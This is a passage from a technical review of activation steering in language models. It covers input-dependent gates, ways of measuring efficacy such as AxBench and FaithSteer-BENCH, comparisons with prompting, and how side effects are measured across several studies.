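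They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Mean differences, each layer separately | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| Mean differences, in sequence | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| In sequence, with all three terms | 0.51% | 0.72% |

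In Gemma, computing the vectors in sequence helped more than the two extra terms did. In both models, the gain those terms added was about as large as the variation between runs, so it is less certain. The method uses feedback only while computing the vectors. The experimenter calculates every u(k) in advance from averages over training examples, and every new prompt receives the same vectors.

### Strength that depends on the input

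The simplest way to adapt the intervention to the input is to make its strength depend on a measurement of the activation. Removal does this, as did GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen. Cai and colleagues also used variable-strength vectors, which improved on constant ones at late layers.

Such a rule still leaves open whether a prompt needs steering at all. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use two factors to decide how far to move an activation. One reduces the push when the activation x already points along the desired direction μ:

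s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos(x, μ)))

With κ = 5, an activation whose cosine similarity with μ is −0.2 gets 88% of the maximum push, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.2 gets 12%.

The other factor is a *gate*, which weakens or cancels the push on prompts unlike the examples used to build it. The researchers score how far the activation at the last prompt token lies from those examples and find the share r of reference prompts that lie closer. The gate is

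g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p = 0.7, the 70% of reference prompts closest to the examples receive the full push, a prompt at r = 0.85 receives half, and a prompt farther from the examples than every reference prompt receives none. The researchers calculate g once per prompt and keep it for the whole answer. They built the steering from TruthfulQA and then measured how far the gate opened on other tests.

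| Test | Average gate, Llama-3.1-8B | Average gate, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 49.9% | 15.9% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 30.5% | 25.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | below 0.1% |

The loss of about 15% on TruthfulQA follows from the formula. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of g is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A higher p reduces the loss but lets more of the push through on other inputs. In Llama, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the TruthfulQA score (the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones) from 62.1% to 66.3%, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 49.7% to 43.6%. Without steering, Llama scored 43.0% on TruthfulQA and 48.7% on GSM8K.

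Gates can also be added to a fixed vector. For this, Dalili and colleagues designed a simpler gate based on the distance ρ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest undesired example:

g = 1 / (1 + (ρ / ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

The large exponent makes the gate almost an on-off switch. A prompt 1% closer than the reference distance ρ_ref receives 88% of the push, and one 1% further away receives 12%. With the gate, all four steering methods tested in Llama, including addition of a difference of means, kept accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU close to the unsteered model's, but lost 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA.

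Without a gate, the method by Dalili and colleagues scored 2 to 7 points higher on TruthfulQA than adding a difference of means, depending on the model. With its gate at p = 0.7, it scored higher than the ungated difference of means in Llama (63.6% against 61.0%) but lower in Mistral (60.7% against 63.2%). The variable strength may not explain all of even the ungated lead, because the method also recalculates the direction after each of several small steps, so that the activation follows a curved path. The extra calculations added 32% to text generation time. A faster version added 7% and scored 1.8 points lower.

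It is less clear that the gates separate prompts by whether they need steering. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained worked examples in their own format, while the Natural Questions and TriviaQA prompts reused the instruction from TruthfulQA. The gates closed almost completely on the first pair and only partly on the second, so they may be responding to the format as well as the subject. They might still apply much of the steering to a maths question asked in the style of TruthfulQA.

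## Measuring whether an intervention works

The *efficacy* of an intervention is how much of the intended change in behaviour it produces. The experiments described so far measured it as a shift in logits, as the share of answers that changed, or as a score from a judge model. The same vector can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Probabilities, choices and written text

Many tests use questions with two answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. Let m be the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. If the model considers only these two answers, the probability of the matching one is

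p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Researchers report the average shift in m or p, or the *choice rate*, the share of questions on which the matching answer is the more probable one. In other tests, the model writes freely, and a person, a program or another language model scores the text.

Suppose a vector should make a model recommend trains over planes, and four questions offer the two as answers.

| Question | m before | m after | p before | p after |
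|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 18% | 45% |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 27% | 48% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 88% |

The average probability of "train" rises from 33% to 55%, but the choice rate stays at 25% because "plane" is still more probable on the first three questions. The model's written travel advice could also stay the same. If the model always picks its most probable token, making "train" more probable doesn't change the text while another token is still ahead. Written advice also consists of many tokens, and the test measured the vector's effect on only one.

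Such gaps occur in practice. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, adding a difference-of-means vector to Llama-2-13B-Chat's activations raised the average probability of the target answer on questions about hallucination from 0.53 to 0.60, but the choice rate stayed at 58%. In the earlier buried-gold example, the written answer contradicted the letter it began with.

The average change in p mostly reflects questions where p starts near 50%, while the average change in m gives every question the same weight. Adding 1 to m raises p by 23 percentage points when p starts at 50%, but by only 0.6 points when it starts at 99%.

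### What to compare the result with

A higher score after steering can have causes other than the vector's meaning. Five comparisons test the most common ones.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model on the same prompts | The behaviour was already there |
| A random vector of the same length | Any push of that size has this effect |
| The same vector with its sign reversed | Pushing either way has the same effect |
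| New inputs | The vector, layer or strength suits only the inputs used to choose it |
| A well-written prompt | Asking for the behaviour works as well |

The unmodified model often already shows some of the behaviour that the intervention is meant to produce. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, for example, the model asked for clarification on 40% of the test requests before any steering.

A random vector is a weak control because most of its length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a stronger control, a difference of means computed after shuffling the examples between the two classes. This vector comes from real activations but has no systematic connection to the concept.

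Reversing the sign of the steering vector should reduce the behaviour. This test works better for sentiment than for a concept such as apple trees, which an unsteered model rarely mentions.

Testing on new inputs matters when choosing the strength as well as when computing the vector. If an experimenter tries 14 strengths on the same five prompts and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to chance. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes this bias.

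Prompting is the most demanding comparison, because chat models are trained to follow instructions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the question "How can I make a cake?" follows an instruction to refer to programming constructs and data structures, even where they are irrelevant.

Xu made this comparison for the analogy vector described earlier, using 300 new prompts. The scores combine the quality of the analogies with the fluency and relevance of the answers.

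| Model | Unmodified | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.58 | 4.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.22 | 3.94 | 4.54 |

The third column shows that steering produced only about half the improvement that asking the model directly for analogies did. The first two columns alone suggest that steering succeeded.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used comparison of steering methods. It covers 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and the researchers collected 72 ordinary responses for contrast. They used these examples to build steering vectors and to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested the steering methods at two layers of each model.

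The test uses ten everyday instructions per concept. The researchers steered the model at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The final score is the *harmonic mean*:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

S is zero if any of the three is zero. The next table applies the formula to possible answers to "How do I bake a cake?" when the target concept is the Golden Gate Bridge.

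| Response | c | i | f | Ordinary average | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe without the bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge that barely mentions cake | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| "Bridge" repeated a hundred times | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives points only when all three qualities are present, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33 points to a model that ignores the steering completely. A method's average over many responses still doesn't show how much their scores vary. An average of 0.9 could come from six responses in ten that score 1.5 and four that score zero.

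The table shows each method's average score across the two models and their layers, and how often it beat the sparse autoencoder on the same concept, counting ties as half a win.

| Method | Average score | Wins against the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
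| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | – |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Vector trained with the language-modelling loss | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting ranked first, followed by the fine-tuning methods, with the simplest ways of computing a vector far behind. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts in text, with an AUROC of 0.940, but one of the worst for steering. The two-dimensional example of a probe and a mean difference predicts this pattern.

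The ranking has no entry for the unmodified model, so its lower half is less informative than it looks. Xenos and colleagues later tested unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 AxBench concepts. The models scored between 0.159 and 0.169, presumably because ordinary answers sometimes contain the concept by chance. The sparse autoencoder's score of 0.165 may therefore reflect almost no steering, though the two studies used different sets of concepts and partly different models.

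The poor result for trained vectors is also misleading. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the vector trained with the language-modelling loss scored 0.001, but in a later study, a constant vector trained with the same kind of loss at the same layer scored 0.504. The ranking evidently depends on how the methods were implemented as well as on the methods themselves.

#### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

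Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench because their features had poor labels. AxBench used automatic descriptions, which Wu and colleagues themselves say often focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching their activity to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate strength for each feature.

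With these labels, features steered Gemma-2-9B nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting. The result supports their explanation, because a feature is unlikely to produce the concept in its label if the label is wrong. But their method selects concepts for which a good feature exists, while a user usually starts with a concept and needs a vector for it. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier for every method.

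### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, changed the top of the ranking by measuring a prompt's effect on the activations. They ran the model twice on the same response, once after an instruction that asks for the behaviour and once after the plain instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's contribution. This contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

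Their method therefore lets the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly it applies at each token. All three are trained so that the activations without the prompt match those with it. The most successful version makes this edit at every layer and trains all the edits together. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 for single-layer methods, and scores on the same concepts for methods that edit every layer.

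| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating the prompt, constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitating the prompt, variable strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer had already slightly outperformed prompting, and the new method widened the lead to only 4% in the larger model but 19% in the smaller one. The lead in the smaller model comes from stronger expression of the concept, however, and the answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

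The results only partly support the idea that variable strength matters most. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the all-layer edits to make the desired text more probable instead of matching the prompt's activations, constant strength did better than variable strength in Gemma-2-2B (0.792 against 0.690). Much of the improvement over older methods may come from training the edits at every layer together.

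The same paper shows that a method can look considerably better if the experimenter accepts less coherent text. For traits such as sycophancy, the researchers adjusted each method's strength until its text was as coherent as prompted text, then scored how strongly the trait appeared from 0 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of means at one layer scored 30.2, prompting 95.7 and the new method 96.4. Allowing coherence to fall to 80 out of 100 raised the difference-of-means score to 49.8.

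AxBench also covers only three qualities of a response. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* included a wider set of side effects and found no steering method that improved on prompting overall.

### How far to trust a judge model

Most of these rankings depend on scores from a language model, which introduces errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that matched the target concept but received a concept score of 0. They also ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates, who tended to be more generous on some scores than the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The trial gave no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

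Such a bias is particularly worth checking for in AxBench because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and also serves as the judge. In Jørgensen and Hansen's version of the test, it writes the steering prompts as well. A prompt that describes a concept in the judge's own terms could have an advantage over a vector that produces a slightly different version of the concept.

Scores also change with details of the procedure. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a filter that picks sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the output. The filter's developers had reported gains in Gemma-2-9B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The new test used Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found no gains. The studies also differed in how they sampled text and chose the intervention strength, so the change of judge may not explain the different results. Absolute scores from different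 studies are therefore hard to compare, even when both use AxBench concepts.

A minimum standard for text quality can also mislead. Xenos and colleagues tried counting AxBench results only if the judge's fluency and relevance ratings passed a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2, PCA's improvement over the unsteered model appeared to grow from 96% to 119%. The vectors were the same, but the stricter threshold excluded concepts that PCA handled badly, which raised the average.

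A program can replace the judge when the target is something it can check, such as whether an answer has three sections or is in capital letters. For other targets, people can score a sample of the texts without knowing which method produced each one.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also hide prompts on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this closely, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of two-choice questions and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's *steerability*. If m rises from −3 to −1 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1.

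A negative slope means steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely. Suppose six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1. The average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work, even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found behaviours for which this happened on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The vector worked much better for some behaviours when the target answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B. The researchers had balanced the letters in the examples used to build the vectors, but a model can still respond differently to the same vector depending on where the target answer appears.

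The behaviours ranked similarly by steerability in the two models (rank correlation 0.77). Steerability therefore depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later linked it to how closely the examples agree in direction.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt, then tested steering vectors that had been built without those instructions. Behaviours that were easier to steer without the instructions were usually easier to steer with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. The vectors carried over best when the model behaved similarly with and without the added instruction. This is a practical problem because steering is most useful when a model would otherwise not behave as the user wants.

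### The same vector under changed conditions

*FaithSteer-BENCH* makes changed conditions the centre of the test. It fixes the strength once, on separate data, and then uses three pass marks:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. The choice rate must rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
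- **General ability:** accuracy on unrelated tests may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
- **Robustness:** the probability of the target answer under each changed condition must be at least 80% of its value on ordinary questions.

The changed conditions include giving the model a role, replacing the labels A and B with 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits that the model has to decode. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for refusal, using a difference of means.

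| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, ordinary questions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steered, ordinary questions | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Steered, with a role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Steered, labels 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Steered, Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

None of the four models passed the control test. In three of them the probability rose by less than 0.15, and in Gemma it rose by 0.16 but reached only 0.58. A second method, which steers along a probe's direction, also failed in all four. These results are useful because all eight combinations of model and method raised the average probability and could have passed a more lenient test.

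The robustness results are harder to interpret. When the questions are encoded in Base64, every steered model scores near 0.5, the probability that guessing would give. The simplest explanation is that these models cannot read the encoded questions, and if so, we learn little about steering from the result. The robustness score compares the steered model with its own results on ordinary questions. To measure how much of the steering effect remains, the test would have to compare the steered model with the unmodified one under the same condition.

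This choice also penalises effective vectors. If a model falls to 0.5 under Base64, it keeps at least 80% of its original probability only if that probability was at most 0.625. Gemma passed because it started at 0.58 and fell to 0.48, which is 83%. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 0.77 and fell to 0.51, which is 66%, so it failed despite having a higher probability under both conditions. A vector that reaches the 0.70 needed for the control test will fail the robustness test if Base64 reduces the model to guessing.

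### Writing summaries with a vector, a prompt or both

Tan and colleagues and *FaithSteer-BENCH* both use multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on the summarisation of conversations, news and scientific papers, a task closer to everyday use. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and built each vector from 100 contrast pairs. They steered the summary's topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and scored most of these with classifiers trained for the purpose.

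The table compares steering with prompts that discourage or encourage each property in news summaries written by a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower readability scores mean simpler text.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
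| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At strength 1, steering and prompting had similar effects. At strength 2, steering changed topic and sentiment much more than prompting did. It also reduced the spread of sentiment across summaries from 0.5 to 0.1, so nearly all of them were strongly positive regardless of the news. An intervention can therefore improve the sentiment score while making the summaries less accurate. In larger models, prompting was as effective as steering.

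When the steering strength rose above about 2, the models first invented facts in their summaries that suited the target, especially for sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Toxicity hardly appeared below a strength of 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it, and at that strength the text was already breaking down. Using prompts instead of steering barely affected the quality of the summaries.

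Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a vector at strength 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues recommend combining the two at moderate strength because a weaker vector does less damage. The combination also made a Llama model write toxic summaries at strengths where neither method could alone.

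Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar benefit on instructions about answer format, which a program can check. The table uses the version of their method that edits a single layer and trains on the desired text, and it shows the share of answers that followed the instruction.

| Model | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
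| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Steering alone is at a disadvantage here because some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for that type of instruction cannot specify. When steering is combined with prompting, the prompt supplies the detail and the vector makes the model more likely to follow it. Compared with prompting alone, the combination lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100, with the largest drop in Mistral. For a user who can both write a prompt and change activations, how much a vector improves on a good prompt is more relevant than how well the vector scores on its own.

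## Measuring side effects

A vector that produces the intended behaviour usually changes other behaviour too. A *side effect* is any change other than the intended one, measured against the unmodified model on the same inputs. If M is a score such as accuracy on a knowledge test, the side effect on M is

ΔM = M(steered) − M(unmodified)

*General damage* is a loss of fluency, knowledge or reasoning, which can happen whatever the vector represents. *Entanglement* occurs when steering one concept also changes the model's expression of another. For example, a vector for short answers can make a model seem less expert.

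### Telling damage from entanglement

Reversing the vector's sign helps to separate the two. The changes at strengths α and −α have a part in common and a part that reverses with the sign:

common part = ½ [ΔM(α) + ΔM(−α)]

reversing part = ½ [ΔM(α) − ΔM(−α)]

Suppose a push towards formal language lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points, and a push away from it lowers accuracy by 6. The average change, −4, is common to both directions and suggests general damage. The remainder is +2 for the push towards formality and −2 for the push away, which suggests that formality is entangled with whatever the test measures. This split is only a guide, because a related concept may respond more to a push in one direction than in the other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports a reversing effect in Gemma-2-2B. Some weak pushes raised its accuracy on MMLU, and the gains vanished or became losses when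 the researchers reversed the vectors.

Steering with an unrelated vector is another useful check. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more requests. The model's scores for factual recall and reasoning fell, although it never refused a test question. Steering an unrelated feature lowered overall performance by a similar amount, so the loss was probably an effect of steering in general rather than of the refusal feature.

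Random vectors serve the same purpose, but only if they are applied at the same strength as the intervention under test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* keeps every intervention weak enough to leave the text coherent, and its random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the behaviour under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

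An average score can hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) describes steering models away from social stereotypes. The intervention suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the aggregate scores did not reveal this.

Side effects on closely related behaviour also need their own tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that an intervention should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviour related to the target, and that related behaviour under changed conditions. For a vector that stops a model from refusing harmless requests, the related behaviour is refusing harmful ones, which the model could fail to do even if it kept its fluency and knowledge.

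### An early case: bias features in Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first studies to measure both kinds of side effect. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or political views. They added a constant along each feature's direction, with a steering factor between −20 and 20, and tested the model's knowledge, bias and political opinions.

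For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable when the factor was between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This shared limit suggests that general damage depends more on the size of the intervention than on the feature's meaning. Entanglement, however, varied from feature to feature within the same range. The table shows changes as the factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Measure | Change |
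|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias | +10% |
| Awareness of gender bias | Age bias | +13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The abortion feature did not appear to be active on texts about immigration, yet it changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives had a welcome broad effect, lowering bias scores in all nine categories of the bias test.

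The estimates are noisy because the researchers drew only ten answers per question. They steered the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. In a small comparison, prompting had side effects similar to steering's, so entanglement is not unique to changes in activations.

### SteerScope and the comparison with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published in October 2026, made the comparison much broader. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of them change activations, and the other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. Eleven of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects. Of the rest, one measures how strongly the text expresses the target concept, and three describe properties of the method, such as how much data it needs.

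| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance to the question, following detailed instructions, general knowledge, language understanding, maths |
| Safety and reliability | Answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, social bias on ambiguous questions and on clear ones, belief in common misconceptions |

For each metric j, the researchers calculate the loss dⱼ compared with the unmodified model, as a share of the metric's full range. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 gives 0.4/2 = 0.2. The combined side effect is the plain average:

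D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

They then plot D against concept expression at each strength to get a trade-off curve for every adjustable method. D generally rose as the concept became stronger. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method that edits every layer, raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 in the larger model, with a D of 0.12, and by 1.20 points in the smaller model, with a D of 0.11. Methods that train the intervention usually had better curves than those that compute it directly from recordings.

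Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger D. A user who wants a very strong effect may still choose steering and accept the extra damage. The result also depends on the prompt. The main baseline was a prompt that another model wrote for each concept. The researchers also tried one fixed sentence, which told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense. The table shows both prompts and four steering methods in Gemma-2-9B, in English and on average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the comparison is with the unmodified model in the same language.

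| Method | Concept gain, English → other | Relevance loss, English → other | Fluency loss, English → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 → 1.46 | 0.51 → 0.70 | −0.03 → −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 → 1.32 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.20 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0.66 → 0.89 | 0.14 → 0.21 |
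| Difference of means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

In English, answers produced with A-PSR expressed the concept almost as strongly as those produced with the fixed prompt, and stayed much closer to the question. A-PSR therefore compares well with a crude prompt, but not with a carefully written one.

The concept carried over to other languages better than the quality of the answers did. With HyperSteer, for example, the concept gain hardly changed, but the loss of relevance nearly doubled. Fluency suffered more in the smaller model, where the fluency loss from a difference of means rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages. An experimenter who tests a vector only in English could therefore badly underestimate its side effects.

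#### How far the comparison holds

Giving eleven different metrics equal weight is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the sets for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one, no other method produced both more of the concept and a smaller combined side effect than prompting. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, these figures dropped to 89% and 92%. Equal weighting therefore does not explain the result, but someone who cares about only one or two metrics may find a steering method that suits them better.

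Improvements and losses can also cancel in the average, even after reweighting. For example, a vector that makes a model more cautious reduces its answers to harmful requests, which counts as an improvement, and increases its refusals of harmless ones, which counts as a loss. D can then be near zero even though the model's behaviour has changed a great deal. D therefore measures general damage better than it measures entanglement.

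All methods that edit a single layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors tend to work poorly near the output, so this choice may have disadvantaged simple methods in the smaller model. The choice does not affect A-PSR, which edits every layer. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the answers scored for concept, relevance and fluency were at most 128 tokens long. The results may not apply to current large models or long conversations.

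### Damage that the chosen tests miss

In *How Far Can You Steer*, Raj (2026) has the experimenter set a maximum loss of accuracy, ε, on protected abilities and then look for the strength that changes the target behaviour most within that limit. Raj applied this to difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering each behaviour up and down. The protected abilities were general knowledge, school science and common sense, each measured with a multiple-choice test. A strength qualified only if, on every test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was at least −ε.

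Raj then fixed each strength and tested it on new questions. The table shows how many of the 56 cases had a usable nonzero strength, and how many of those still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget.

| Budget (percentage points) | Usable strength found | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The poor result for the 1-point budget may be partly due to the small size of the tests. Suppose an intervention changes the outcome on 5% of 1,500 questions, with half of those changes being corrections and half new errors. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.6 percentage points. The lower end of the interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the intervention fails the 1-point budget even though it is harmless.

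The interventions chosen for the 3-point budget did more damage outside the protected tests. Accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths figure is uncertain, because Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. A larger fall in maths accuracy is plausible, though, because a written solution can go wrong at many steps, while the protected tests only require the model to choose among given answers.

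In 12 of 288 comparisons of written answers, a steered model was still writing after 4,096 tokens. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this kind of damage. These results also weaken the conclusion about a safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet, since Anthropic checked the model's abilities only with multiple-choice questions.

### Asymmetric effects between behaviours

Tests like these cover a few abilities, but a vector could affect hundreds of behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering for one behaviour changes the others in a set of 67. The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had working vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. With each vector, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths. The prompts ranged from coding tasks to complaints from upset customers. A judge model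 scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. To calculate the size of each effect, the researchers fitted a line to the behaviour's score against steering strength and multiplied its slope by the width of the usable range of strengths.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. In this pattern, vectors that made answers more elaborate also increased initiative and the depth of explanations, and reduced concision. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the effects.

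Many effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with a significant effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs.

Cosine similarity between steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects, although researchers often expect similar vectors to have similar effects. It is the same in both directions, so if steering towards behaviour A increases behaviour B but steering towards B reduces A, it must give the wrong sign for one of the two effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. Raj found a similarly weak link in 1,176 measurements across four models. The correlation between cosine similarity and the effect of one behaviour's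 vector on another behaviour was 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when the sign of the effect was ignored.

### Predicting side effects without steering

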